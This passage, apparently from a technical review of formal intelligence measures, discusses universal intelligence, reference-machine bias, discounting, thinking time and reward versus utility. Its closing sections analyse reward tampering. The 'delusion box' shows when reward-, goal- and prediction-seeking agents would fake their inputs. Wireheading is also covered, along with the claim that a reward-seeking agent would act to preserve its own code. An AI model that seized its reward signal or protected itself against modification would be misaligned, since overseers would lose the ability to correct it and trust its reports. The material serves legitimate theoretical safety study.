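Leike and Hutter attribute AIXI's failures to a lack of exploration. The agent BayesExp adds deliberate exploration and eventually performs close to optimally on average in every environment in their class, whichever reference machine is used. But it has to take actions that it predicts will probably be very harmful or dangerous. Exploration also doesn't remove the bias from Υ, which averages performance using the initial weights, so a biased prior still gives a biased ranking of agents that all learn well.

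### The search for a natural machine

The obvious fix is to allow only simple reference machines. One version requires that a short program can simulate the proposed machine on some standard machine, and perhaps that another short program can do the reverse. Leike and Hutter calculated upper bounds on the lengths of these programs for the bad machines they constructed.

A size limit works against the machine that makes all agents tie. Simulating the standard machine on it takes m bits, so an agent with a lifetime of a million steps would need a million-bit program. The limit is much less effective against dogmatic machines. Simulating the standard machine on a dogmatic one takes only about log₂(1/ε) bits, which is 10 bits for ε = 0.001. Simulating a dogmatic machine on the standard one takes a program that describes the standard machine, ε and the favoured policy, and a policy such as "always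 do nothing" has a very short description. A size limit would therefore exclude elaborate dogmas but could allow the simplest ones. Program size also has to be measured on some standard machine, and the choice of that machine is itself arbitrary.

In 2010, Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing a standard by measuring how natural each universal machine is. He considered how likely each machine is to simulate each other one, with shorter simulation programs being more likely. These probabilities define a random walk from machine to machine. If the walk had a stationary distribution, meaning a stable long-run share of time spent on each machine, that share would measure the machine's naturalness. Leike and Hutter call the attempt remarkable but unsuccessful, because no stationary distribution exists. This rules out Müller's definition of naturalness but does not show that every other definition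 must fail.

Averaging over all machines doesn't remove the choice either, because someone still has to decide how much each machine counts. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) puts a prior over the machines and proves that the result belongs to the same class of priors as ordinary Solomonoff induction. The paper also concludes that no class of machines with desirable properties for induction can allow arbitrary weights.

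Another option is to agree on one machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes a minimal machine as a Schelling point, meaning a choice that people converge on because it stands out. People could still write programs in their preferred languages and translate them. Once everyone agrees on a suitable machine, the paper argues, the specific choice matters little for the paper's bounds on prediction. Using the same machine would also make intelligence scores comparable between laboratories. But we couldn't conclude from this agreement that the learner deserves to outrank "always down", and in the toy example a gap of 4 bits was enough to reverse their ranking.

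*Realism about the external world* (2026) applies a stricter standard, counting a result as a prediction of its theory only if it holds for every universal machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) acknowledges that it replaces an arbitrary prior with an arbitrary machine, but it proves one result that meets this standard. Whichever machine is chosen, the paper's prior includes universes in which the agent and its environment are similar to any desired degree.

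Rankings by universal intelligence can't meet this standard. For any two deterministic agents that behave differently, Hibbard's construction can put half the weight on an environment that rewards only one of them once their actions differ, like the environments in Leike and Hutter's proof about Pareto optimality. The first agent therefore ranks higher under some machine, and the second ranks higher under another.

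*Solomonoff induction*, a book chapter from March 2026, concludes that there is no universal prior. In its view, a prior expresses assumptions that nobody can justify in any absolute sense. If that is right, the useful question is which assumptions suit the purpose of the measure.

### Weights taken from our own world

Hibbard proposes writing the environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations and setting both a minimum and a maximum program length. The minimum keeps a few tiny programs from dominating the score. The maximum makes the number of environments finite, so the weights no longer have to shrink as complexity grows. Short numerical programs also tend to respond smoothly to the agent's actions, as much of the physical world does, so an agent can learn from similar cases. Choosing a programming language still means choosing a machine, but Hibbard does this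 deliberately to skew the environments towards the world we live in.

Universal intelligence tests agents in many environments that we already know to be inconsistent with our universe. Altair's forum post *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure* suggests starting from the usual prior, updating it on data from our universe, and using the resulting probabilities to weight the environments.

Updating on observations can correct some of the bias from the choice of machine. On the second machine in the toy example, one environment has 32 times the weight of another. Their weights would become equal after five observations if the lighter environment assigned each a probability of one and the heavier environment assigned each a probability of one half. But data can't separate environments that agree about everything observed so far. The dogmatic prior relies on this limit, and its hell environment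 keeps its share of the weight as long as the recorded agent follows the dogma.

One objection, raised in a reply to the post, is that the agent itself should do the updating on data. This is a good objection if the measure is meant to capture learning from scratch, because after the update a program with physics built in could score well without having learned any physics. But that is the correct result for someone who wants to know how powerful an agent would be in this universe.

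Vanessa Kosoy develops a similar idea in *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*, with what she calls a quasi-Solomonoff distribution. It starts from a tentative model D of how the universe works and a learning time t, which represents the amount of evidence for D. The model can take three forms:

- A constraint model only separates permitted changes of state from forbidden ones. Kosoy keeps the Solomonoff distribution but conditions it on every change up to time t being permitted.
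- A complete model gives the probability of each next state. D governs the universe until t, and the Solomonoff distribution takes over afterwards.
- A dynamics model gives laws but no starting conditions. Kosoy imagines one universe drawn from the Solomonoff distribution and another that follows D, and keeps only the cases where the two match up to t.

The larger t is, the more strongly the distribution favours universes that continue to behave like D. In a comment on the essay, Kosoy claims that the choice of reference machine asymptotically stops mattering among very complex environments, which this distribution samples. She recommends a detailed D and a very simple machine, preferably the lambda calculus, a minimal formal language for defining functions.

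The asymptotic claim needs a proof, which the essay doesn't give. As environments become more complex, a difference of c bits becomes a smaller fraction of an environment's complexity K, but it can still change the environment's weight by a factor of 2ᶜ. In Legg and Hutter's setting, an agent that follows the dogma of a dogmatic prior never gathers evidence that overturns it, however long it runs. A simple machine makes such a prior less likely, which is a reason to follow Kosoy's recommendation even without the asymptotic claim.

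### Choosing the goals as well

*Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2010) makes the weights an explicit part of the definition. Goertzel wants to capture the intelligence of people and practical AI systems, which are partly general and partly specialised for particular environments and goals. He therefore defines "pragmatic general intelligence" relative to a distribution over environments, ν, and a distribution over goals, γ.

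A goal here is a function that turns a history into rewards, and the agent receives its current goal as an input. Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, restates the formula as

Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × τ(g, μ, T) × V(π, μ, g, T),

with one term for every combination of an environment μ, a goal g and a time interval T. The factor γ(g, μ) is the weight of the goal in that particular environment, so finding food can matter a great deal in a forest and not at all in a chess game. The factor τ is 1 if the interval's length makes sense for the goal and 0 if it doesn't. V is the total reward that the agent can expect for that goal during the interval. The definition applies only where the sum converges.

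In the average of utility functions discussed earlier, a function u and its opposite 1 − u can cancel out. Separating goals from environments avoids this problem because an agent that knows which of the two to pursue can do well on both. A second version of the measure also divides each term by the computing resources used.

Goertzel also defines intellectual breadth, which depends on how evenly an agent's success is spread over contexts. He turns the weighted successes into shares that add up to 1 and takes their entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. An agent that succeeds in only one context has a breadth of 0 bits, and one with equal shares in eight contexts has 3 bits. Breadth doesn't depend on the overall level of success, so an agent with equally low weighted success in all eight also has 3 bits.

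Hibbard's theorem is not an objection to pragmatic general intelligence, because Goertzel never claims that the score is independent of the weights. An assessor who puts all of ν's weight on chess will rank Deep Blue near the top, but the choice of ν makes clear that the score measures chess ability. The difficulty is justifying a choice of ν and γ for a general measure. Two assessors with different distributions may rank the same agents in opposite orders, and the formula contains no basis for preferring either ranking.

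Evolution is one possible source of a less arbitrary distribution. Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence*, propose environments drawn from evolving populations. Much of the challenge there comes from other agents, as it did for our ancestors, rather than from the random structure of a short program. But someone still has to specify the first population, how it changes and the world its members compete in, and each of these affects which abilities are useful.

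### A vote among environments

Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, replaces the weighted sum with an election. He considers only deterministic agents and environments, and compares two agents at a time instead of giving each a number. Every environment votes for the agent that earns more total reward in it, or for a tie if they earn the same. Alexander defends ignoring the size of the lead by noting that every environment has a counterpart that is identical except that its rewards are 10,000 times as large.

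Combining the environments' votes requires a rule, and simple majority voting can produce a cycle even with three environments. Suppose agent A beats B in environments 1 and 2, B beats C in environments 2 and 3, and C beats A in environments 1 and 3. Each agent then loses to another by two votes to one, so majority voting gives no consistent ranking.

An ultrafilter avoids such circles. It is a list of winning blocs, which are the sets of voters whose agreement decides an election, and it has to satisfy four conditions:

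- The empty set is not a winning bloc.
- A winning bloc still wins if more voters join it.
- The voters that two winning blocs have in common also form a winning bloc.
- For any set of voters, either that set or the set of all the others is a winning bloc.

The third condition guarantees a consistent ranking. If A beats B throughout one winning bloc and B beats C throughout another, then A beats C in every environment the two blocs share, and the condition ensures that these shared environments also form a winning bloc. Simple majorities violate this condition. With three environments, 1 and 2 form a majority, and so do 2 and 3, but environment 2, the only one they share, is not a majority.

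One way to satisfy all four conditions is to let a bloc win whenever it contains environment 2. Environment 2 is then a dictator, and the comparison becomes a test in that environment alone. With finitely many voters, every ultrafilter has a dictator. This fits Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that with finitely many voters and at least three candidates, any voting rule that satisfies two mild fairness conditions has a dictator. Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann showed in 1972 that, for an infinite electorate, a free ultrafilter gives a rule that satisfies these conditions without a dictator.

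Alexander compares agents through an election in which environments vote and a free ultrafilter determines which sets of environments can decide the winner. No finite set can, so his comparison ignores any finite set of environments, whereas in Legg and Hutter's measure a finite set determines almost the entire score. Alexander considers their emphasis on simple environments a defect, since almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits and yet contribute almost nothing. His alternative goes to the other extreme, because failing in the million simplest environments would never make an agent lose an election.

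In exchange, Alexander can prove theorems comparing the intelligence of related agents. One concerns a team that acts as agent A if the first observation is an even number and as agent B if it is odd. If A is more intelligent than A′ and B is more intelligent than B′, then the team of A and B is more intelligent than the team of A′ and B′. But a team is also exactly as intelligent as one of its members, because either the environments with an even first observation or those with an odd one form a winning bloc, and the votes of the others don't count. The measure therefore gives a team no credit for combining its members' strengths.

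Which agent ranks higher also depends on the choice of ultrafilter, much as Υ depends on the choice of reference machine. If the voters include all computable environments of this kind, two agents that behave differently each win in infinitely many of them, so some free ultrafilters rank the first agent higher and others the second. Alexander accepts this and suggests that different electorates may measure different kinds of intelligence. One can write down a reference machine, but mathematicians have proved that nobody can give a concrete example of a free ultrafilter, even though free ultrafilters exist. We therefore can't use Alexander's method to determine which of two such agents is more intelligent.

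## Time: horizons, discounting and the cost of computation

A measure of intelligence must specify how much a late reward counts. It can also account for how long the agent thinks before each action. Legg and Hutter handle late rewards by capping the total reward, and they deliberately leave out thinking time.

### A fast start or a better finish

Legg and Hutter describe two agents. One soon finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 in every cycle. The other explores for 80 cycles, earning an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the first has earned about 90 in total and the second only 36.

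Which agent is better depends on when the assessor stops counting, because the explorer catches up later. After n cycles, where n is above 80, the quick starter has 0.9n and the explorer has 16 + (n − 80), or n − 64. These totals are equal when 0.1n = 64, which is at cycle 640, when each agent has 576. The explorer leads from then on, and by cycle 1,000 it has 936 to the quick starter's 900.

If the assessor never stops, both totals grow without limit. The standard remedy is geometric discounting, which multiplies the reward in cycle i by γⁱ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 ten cycles away and about 0.004 a hundred cycles away. Legg and Hutter put the agent's effective horizon at 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 cycles here. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* instead uses ln(1/2)/ln γ, the time in which the weight falls by half, which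 is 13.5 cycles here.

Dividing the discounted sum by the sum of the discounts gives a weighted average of the rewards, which makes the two agents easy to compare.

| Discount | Quick starter | Explorer |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ = 0.95 (horizon 20) | 0.9 | 0.213 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.998 (horizon 500) | 0.9 | 0.882 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.999 (horizon 1,000) | 0.9 | 0.938 |
| 1/i² | 0.9 | 0.206 |

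With geometric discounting, the order changes at a horizon of about 600 cycles. Legg and Hutter reject any fixed horizon because, for any horizon, some task needs a longer one. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. They also want a single definition of intelligence, whereas geometric discounting gives a different definition for each γ.

Legg and Hutter find it more promising to multiply the reward in cycle i by 1/i². Under this discount, about half of the remaining weight for an agent of age k falls in the next k cycles, so its horizon grows as it gets older and nobody has to choose a time scale. They remark that people aged k years also seldom plan more than k years ahead.

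The last row of the table shows a drawback. The first cycle has 61 percent of the total weight, so a score that starts at the agent's birth mostly measures its earliest moves. At age 80 the explorer has a horizon of 80 cycles and good reason to value what it has learned, but less than 1 percent of the weight is left.

### A cap on total reward

Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite and sets a preference between early and late rewards. Legg and Hutter instead cap the total reward at 1, so they can add up rewards without discounting. The rewards in each of these reward-summable environments then determine its time preference.

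A game that gives a reward of 0.9 or 1.0 every cycle forever exceeds the cap on total reward, but scaled versions that end can stay within it. If one version divides every reward by 100 and ends after cycle 100, the quick starter scores 0.9 and the explorer 0.36. If another divides every reward by 1,000 and ends after cycle 1,000, the quick starter still scores 0.9 but the explorer scores 0.936. The measure includes both versions, weighted by the lengths of their programs.

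The cap therefore removes γ from the formula, but time preference still depends on the reference machine, which determines those lengths. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter described the horizon as the only nontrivial choice on which AIXI depends, and the reference machine as a slight influence. That influence is harder to call slight when the machine also determines the balance between early and late rewards.

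The playground slide example shows how a built-in time preference works. The environment sends its first signal before the agent has acted, so actions can first earn a reward in cycle 2. An agent that always rests at the bottom earns 1/64 + 1/128 + 1/256 + …, a total of 1/32. An agent that climbs at every opportunity earns nothing in cycle 2, 1/8 in cycle 3, nothing in cycle 4, 1/32 in cycle 5 and so on, a total of 1/6.

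These are the rewards of a simpler slide, which always gives 1/16 for resting and 1 for sliding, after geometric discounting with γ = 1/2. A discount this steep can change which plan is best. Suppose the climb takes four cycles instead of one. Without discounting, five cycles of rest on the simpler slide earn 5/16, while four cycles of climbing and one of sliding earn 1. If every reward halves with each cycle, the slide is worth only 1/16 by the time the agent reaches the top. Five cycles of rest are worth about 0.12, nearly twice as much, so the agent should stay at the bottom. E also contains versions of the long climb whose rewards shrink more slowly, and in those the agent should climb.

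### Whether the cap describes the world

Altair's post *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure* objects that a bound on all future reward does not reflect reality, and that this may matter infinitely. One reply is that without a bound we might have to compare infinities. For example, the quick starter and the explorer both have infinite totals, so the totals can't rank them, even though the explorer's lead grows in every cycle after 640.

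The reply is right about sums, but we can also compare the agents by long-run average reward, which ranks the explorer (1.0) above the quick starter (0.9). But a finite delay does not affect an average over infinite time, so an agent that wastes its first million cycles can still get a perfect score. The average may also fail to exist. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* studies sequences of alternating runs of ones and zeros. If each run is twice as long as the one before, the average keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds.

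Legg and Hutter answer that in their more accurate framework, which has a separate goal system, the bound would apply to that system and not to the universe. The goal system could enforce the bound by discounting.

That answers the complaint that physics contains no such bound. But no environment in E represents the goal of an agent that cares equally about every year of an endless future, because equal positive rewards would eventually add up to more than any bound.

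### What happens to late rewards

Within one environment, the cap forces late rewards to shrink towards zero. No history can contain more than ten rewards of 0.1 or more than a thousand of 0.001. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, argue that this favours hasty agents, which collect reward before it runs out. A very intelligent agent might work out how an environment functions only after most of the reward has gone, and then score little better than a random agent. They add that an environment needs a longer description if much of its reward comes in late cycles.

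The extra description can be very short, though. If an environment gives no reward for n cycles and then starts as usual, its program must also specify n, which adds about K(n) bits, but the rewards keep their full size. If specifying 1,000 takes 20 bits, a delay of 1,000 cycles reduces the environment's weight to about a millionth of its original value. Geometric discounting with γ = 0.95 would reduce the value of the same rewards to about 5 × 10⁻²³ of the original.

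Delays of a round number of cycles reduce an environment's weight even less. A short program can print a 1 followed by a hundred zeros, so an environment that gives no reward for 10¹⁰⁰ cycles may need only a few dozen extra bits to describe. Most numbers have no such short program and need roughly as many bits as they have binary digits, so for a typical delay of n cycles the weight falls slightly faster than 1/n.

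Universal intelligence therefore penalizes delay heavily within an environment but only mildly across environments. The complaint about hasty agents holds for an environment such as the slide, where an agent that explores for 80 cycles misses almost all the reward. It doesn't hold where rewards start late, because the agent can explore during the opening cycles without losing reward, provided its observations are informative.

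### Plans that the agent will keep

A discount can also make an agent abandon its own plans. Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but after 30 days they take the $100 immediately instead of waiting another day for $110. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, worked out exactly which discounts avoid such reversals.

They let the discount change with age, and write d(k, t) for the weight that an agent at time k gives to a reward at time t. The agent is time-consistent if it never changes its plans merely because time has passed. Lattimore and Hutter prove that this is true in every environment exactly when, for each k, there is a constant α(k) such that

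d(k, t) = α(k) × d(1, t) for every t from k onwards.

To keep an agent's preferences consistent over time, the ratio between the weights of two future rewards must stay the same as the rewards get closer. Hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward by 1 plus a multiple of the delay, changes this ratio. If the multiple is 1 per day, $110 in 31 days is worth 110/32, or about $3.44, and $100 in 30 days is worth 100/31, or about $3.23. Thirty days later, the $110 is worth $55 and the $100 is worth its full amount, so the agent now prefers the $100.

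Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that geometric discounting is the only consistent kind if a reward's weight depends only on its delay. Lattimore and Hutter's theorem allows many other consistent discounts if the weight depends on the date. The 1/i² discount is consistent despite its growing horizon, because a reward in cycle 100 always counts four times as much as one in cycle 200. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* also gives every cycle a permanent weight for consistency, and *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) recommends combining consistency with a growing horizon. A fixed lifetime is consistent too, but someone has to know its length in advance.

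An inconsistent agent can do as badly as possible. In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, the agent can move right, which earns nothing, or up, which earns 2/3 at the second step, 3/4 at the third and so on towards 1. An agent that always looks exactly two steps ahead moves right, intending to go up at the next step. At that step, it sees a slightly larger reward one step further on and moves right again. It repeats this forever and never earns anything. An agent with a geometric discount of 0.95 goes up at the fourth step and earns 4/5.

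Chess programs that search to a fixed depth have the same kind of sliding horizon. Lattimore and Hutter observe that this rarely seems to do serious harm, presumably because few strategic games reward delay in this way. They also prove that a nearly consistent discount can cause only a small loss, so rounding errors in γ do little harm.

An undiscounted sum is consistent, since all its weights are equal. Lattimore and Hutter call Legg and Hutter's approach elegant because an environment can express much more complex time preferences than a discount can. However, whoever controls the agent loses a simple way to adjust how short-sighted it is.

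Even with the cap, procrastination can be harmful. Suppose that going up ends all further payments, so that the total in the example stays below 1 and the environment belongs to E. Without a discount, waiting one more step always increases the eventual reward, but waiting forever earns nothing. This environment has no best policy, because every policy can be improved on.

### Whether thinking time should count

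All these sums measure time in cycles, and in each cycle the environment waits as long as the agent needs to choose an action. Two agents that always choose the same actions therefore have the same universal intelligence, however much computation each one uses.

Other definitions include the limits under which an agent works. Ray Kurzweil describes intelligence as making the best use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. Pei Wang, an AI researcher, defined it in 1995 as the ability of an information-processing agent to "adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources". Legg and Hutter quote both and argue that adding such limits is unnecessary or wrong. If the limits are unavoidable, every agent is already subject to them. If they are not, someone might discover a vastly more powerful way of computing, and it would be odd to say that the resulting machines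 were not intelligent. We also wouldn't call a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller.

The rat example is a good argument against treating efficiency as intelligence. The claim that limits are superfluous is weaker, because Υ scores policies, and a policy is only a rule for choosing actions. Υ gives a rule full credit for its actions even if computing them would take an exhaustive search lasting longer than the age of the universe, so the unavoidable limits of real machines don't affect the score. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe raise a related worry, that ignoring computing time makes intelligent systems look easier to build than they are.

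AIXI, the agent at the top of Legg and Hutter's scale, would not count as intelligent under Wang's definition, because an agent with unlimited computing power never has to cope with insufficient resources. Legg and Hutter treat computational efficiency as a separate quantity, and they call finding the algorithms that achieve the most intelligence per unit of computing a key goal of AI. Their measure does reward efficient use of data, because an agent that learns in fewer cycles has more of them left in which to collect reward.

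Goertzel's second version of pragmatic general intelligence measures intelligence per unit of computing. Suppose one agent has a success of 0.9 and uses 1,000 units of computing in every context, while another has a success of 0.1 and uses 10 units. Dividing success by computing gives 0.0009 and 0.01, so the weaker agent scores about 11 times as high. A policy that always takes the same action needs hardly any computing and could score higher than both. The quotient is useful for choosing between agents of similar ability, but as a measure of intelligence it can misrank agents whose abilities differ widely.

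### Putting a clock on the test

A practical test can't wait a century for an answer, but setting a time limit creates new problems. As Hernández-Orallo (2009), in *On Evaluating Agent Performance in a Fixed Period of Time*, points out, an agent can deliberately vary its pace. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe go through several scoring rules for a fixed period and find a way to exploit most of them:

- If the score is the total reward, a very fast agent that plays slightly better than chance can win by taking an enormous number of actions.
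- If the test gives every action an equal slot of time, fast agents waste most of it waiting, and no slot suits agents of all speeds.
- If the score is the average reward per action, an agent can play fast and at random until its average is positive, and then stop.

Their solution is to count fewer of the agent's rewards the longer it is idle at the end of the period. If the agent has taken n actions, the last of them at time t, and the period ends at time τ, the score is the average of the first n × t/τ rewards, with that number rounded down. An agent that takes its tenth and last action 30 seconds into a one-minute period is scored on its first five rewards. If an agent stops so early that n × t/τ rounds down to 0, it scores 0.

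This makes it risky to rest after a lucky streak, but the rule always drops the most recent rewards, good or bad. If the first five of those ten actions went well and the next five badly, waiting until the minute ended would drop the bad ones. An agent that knows when the period ends can therefore still benefit from stopping.

The test also needs environments that respond quickly, so Hernández-Orallo and Dowe replace K with a complexity that adds the logarithm of the environment's longest response time to the length of its program. If the logarithm is base 2, an environment that takes 1,024 times as long to respond counts as 10 bits more complex and is less likely to appear in the test.

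Their "anytime" test is designed for agents of any speed, and an assessor can stop it at any moment. It starts with the simplest environments and allows one microsecond for the first. The time allowed then grows by half after each environment. After 34 increases the agent has about one second per environment, and after 46 it has about two minutes, though the test has taken only about four minutes up to that point. The complexity of the environments depends on the agent's results, rising by half after an average reward of 1 and falling by half after an average reward of −1. If an agent fails on purpose to get easier environments, the bad results still count towards its final score.

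The importance of speed depends on the length of the test. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expect a human to score 0 if the test ends within microseconds and above 0 if it lasts several minutes, whereas a very fast superintelligent agent would do well from the start. Setting a time limit seems more informative than applying a fixed penalty for slowness, since it shows how much an agent achieves in the time available. But the score then means little unless the duration of the test is also reported.

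### An environment that does not wait

The anytime test sets an external limit on the agent's time, but each environment still pauses until the agent acts. *A Measure of Real-Time Intelligence* (Gavane, 2014) lets the environment change at any step of the agent's computation, so an agent that thinks for too long may choose an action for a situation that no longer exists.

Suppose the value of rewards on the playground slide halved with every step of computing instead of with every cycle. Ten extra steps before the agent's first move would then reduce the value of every later reward by a factor of 1,024. The agent would climb only if the better plan's rewards made up for the time spent finding it.

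This avoids the problem with Goertzel's quotient, because the only penalty for computing is the reward the agent misses in the meantime. The rat's small brain does not raise its score, and machines that used a new and vastly faster kind of computer would score higher. This also lets Legg and Hutter's unavoidable limits affect the score, which their own formula does not.

Gavane proves that some agents come arbitrarily close to the theoretical maximum, and that an agent's intelligence depends on how many computations it can carry out in parallel. To score a policy, the assessor therefore also has to specify the machine that runs it. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, treat that machine as part of the environment.

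## Reward signal or utility function

Legg and Hutter score an agent by the rewards it receives. In *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure*, Altair asks whether utility functions could replace the rewards, and whether someone could prove the two versions equivalent. In *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*, Kosoy says the method can accommodate general utility functions just as easily. That is close to true if the utility depends only on the agent's actions and observations.

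### Converting one into the other

Total reward is already a utility function of the history. To go the other way, the environment can pay the agent the change in utility at each step:

r_k = u(h_k) − u(h_{k−1}),

where h_k is the history after step k. When we add up the payments, the intermediate utilities cancel, and the total is the final utility minus the initial one.

Suppose a robot's utility is the share of ten plates that stand on a shelf. It shelves two plates in the first step and five more in the second, then knocks three off in the third. Its utility goes from 0 to 0.2, then 0.7, then 0.4. If the reward at each step is the change in utility, the rewards are 0.2, 0.5 and −0.3, which add up to the final utility of 0.4.

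The last payment is negative, and Legg and Hutter allow only rewards between 0 and 1. Adding a constant to every payment would remove the minus sign, but a longer history would then earn more, which matters if the agent can stop early. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) gives the example of a slot machine. Nobody should quit one that always pays between 0 and 1 dollars, but everyone should immediately quit one that always pays between −1 and 0.

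A better fix is to reward the agent only for utility it can no longer lose. Let m(h) be the lowest final utility still possible after history h, and let each reward be the increase in m. A longer history can rule out outcomes but cannot add any, so m never falls and no reward is negative. If the robot's job lasts three steps and any plate may break until the end, the robot gets zero reward for the first two steps and 0.4 for the third.

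For a history that never ends, this works only if m(h) approaches the utility of the whole history. Wyeth and Hutter guarantee this by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which means the gap between the best and worst utilities still possible shrinks to zero as the history grows. For example, if step n can change the utility by at most 2⁻ⁿ, all the steps after the tenth together can change it by less than 0.001.

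The earlier procrastination example violates the condition because an agent that waits forever gets 0, even though at every moment it could still get nearly 1. Wyeth and Hutter prove that a best policy exists for every continuous utility function, while the procrastination example has none.

If u is continuous, computable and between 0 and 1, a program can therefore simulate an environment and give rewards that add up to u, at least to any desired accuracy. This program is itself one of the environments in Legg and Hutter's set, so their measure already averages over utility functions of the history and gives simple ones more weight, much as Altair's post proposes.

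### When a history may stop

Wyeth and Hutter drop rewards, so their environments produce only observations. Their version of AIXI can maximise the expected value of any continuous utility function u. Their motive is partly safety. They think an AIXI that maximises reward would arguably seek power, even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards the creators chose, so they want agents whose goals people can specify directly.

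AIXI's mixture includes programs that predict the beginning of a history and then never print another observation. No algorithm can find and remove all such programs, so the probabilities of the next observation may add up to less than 1. The meaning of the missing probability could be left vague in the reward version, but replacing the reward signal with a utility function requires interpreting it.

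The missing probability could be the chance that the agent dies. In that case, u has to assign a utility to histories that end. Alternatively, it could represent ignorance about what comes next, because the program has stopped predicting. In that case, Wyeth and Hutter consider every way of spreading the missing probability over possible continuations and use the lowest expected utility that results. This value is called a Choquet integral.

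The choice can reverse a ranking. In one of their examples, the safe action gives a reward of 1 at every step. The dangerous action gives a reward of 2, but each time it is taken, there is a 50% chance that the interaction stops before the reward arrives. Rewards at step t have a weight of 2⁻ᵗ.

| Policy | Value if stopping is death | Value if stopping is ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 1 | 1 |
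| Always dangerous | 2/3 | 4/3 |

If stopping means death, the agent receives no reward afterwards. If it means ignorance about what follows, the worst possible continuation still gives a reward of 1 at every step, because the only rewards in the example are 1 and 2. In that case, the dangerous policy has the higher value.

The two readings agree whenever 0 is a possible reward and no reward is negative, because the worst continuation then gives zero reward, as death does. This is why ordinary AIXI did not need the distinction. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a chance of death. The pessimistic value also has the technical advantage that, for a suitable u, a program can approach it from below with ever-higher estimates, which is not generally possible under the death reading when rewards can be negative. But they admit that ignorance alone is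 no reason to assume the worst.

### Facts the agent never observes

A reply to Altair's post denies that rewards and utilities are equivalent, because a utility function over states of the world may depend on things the agent can't fully observe. The conversion still gives the right total in such cases, but it changes what the agent knows.

Suppose the player in the Two Coins Game never sees the coins, and each coin lands heads 80 percent of the time. If every win pays a dollar at once, the player can try different guesses and discover that "two" wins twice as often as "one". If instead the player's utility is the number of wins but nobody reports them, the player has no evidence of the bias. If it starts out believing the coins are fair, it will keep guessing "one" and expect five wins in ten rounds, when the true average is 3.2. The same learning program therefore scores differently in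 the two games, although the score in both is the number of wins.

Delaying all payment until the last round would leave the player ignorant again, but an endless game has no last round. The reward in Legg and Hutter's measure gives the assessor a score and shows the agent what to aim for. If a hidden utility function replaces the reward, the agent has to get its goal from its design or as an input, as in Goertzel's measure.

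### The delusion box

The main argument for utility functions is that a reward-seeking agent can gain by seizing control of its reward signal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had argued that AIXI would find ways to do this, according to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) analyses this possibility for reward-seeking, goal-seeking, prediction-seeking and knowledge-seeking agents, the same four types Hibbard lists.

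Ring and Orseau put a device between the environment and the agent that can replace any observation with another. At each step, the agent's action has two parts, one for the environment and one that programs the device. The device initially passes everything through unchanged. They assume that the agent has explored enough to be as confident as necessary that the device exists.

The reward-seeking agent can program the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. Let P be its probability that the box exists and r̄ the average reward it expects if it doesn't use the box. Using the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would get full reward in a world without a box. Using it is therefore better once

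P > 1/(2 − r̄).

An agent that earns a reward of 0.5 honestly switches by the time P exceeds two thirds, and one that earns 0.9 switches by the time P exceeds about 91 percent. A higher honest reward delays the switch, but only the maximum reward prevents it.

The goal-seeking agent gets its utility when its observations indicate that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the value. Suppose three fake observations would be enough to indicate success, while real success would take 13 steps. Faking it is better if P exceeds 2³⁻¹³, or about 0.1 percent. The prediction-seeking agent also uses the box, since a repetitive sequence it makes itself is easier to predict than the world.

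Only the knowledge-seeking agent has a reason to avoid constant use of the box. It seeks observations that rule out as many hypotheses as possible, and it learns nothing about the world from the output of a program it wrote itself. The argument covers an ideal version that already knows the true environment, and Ring and Orseau expect a learning version to behave similarly. They present all four results as statements with supporting arguments, not as theorems. Hibbard adds that the knowledge-seeking agent's utility function is too specialised for people who want to give an agent some other task.

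Two of the three agents that use the box have utility functions and no reward. Replacing the reward signal with a utility function is therefore not enough to prevent use of the box if the function still depends on the agent's inputs. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents end up worse informed than the reward-seeking agent because they have to replace their view of the world. The reward-seeking agent needs to falsify only the reward and can still see everything else.

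If the environment can also rewrite the agent's code, it becomes important for the agent to see more than its reward, because an agent with a guaranteed reward can lose it only if a rewrite turns it into a different agent. Ring and Orseau argue that, in a simplified case, the best policy for a reward-seeking agent is then the same as the best policy for an agent that aims only to preserve its code.

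*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes the true reward, ř = u(s), where s is the state of the world, from the reward the agent observes, r = d(ř), where d is any distortion the agent has introduced. An agent that makes d always return 1 gets the maximum observed reward even if its true reward is very low, which is called "wireheading". Universal intelligence adds up r, so such an agent scores highly.

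Legg and Hutter compare an agent that controls its own reward to a person taking drugs, and say that such control would make their framework meaningless. Their more accurate framework has a separate goal system, which could compute ř from the state of the world, and the assessor could take the score from there. An agent that still tried to maximize only r would behave the same way, but it would get a low score for using the box.

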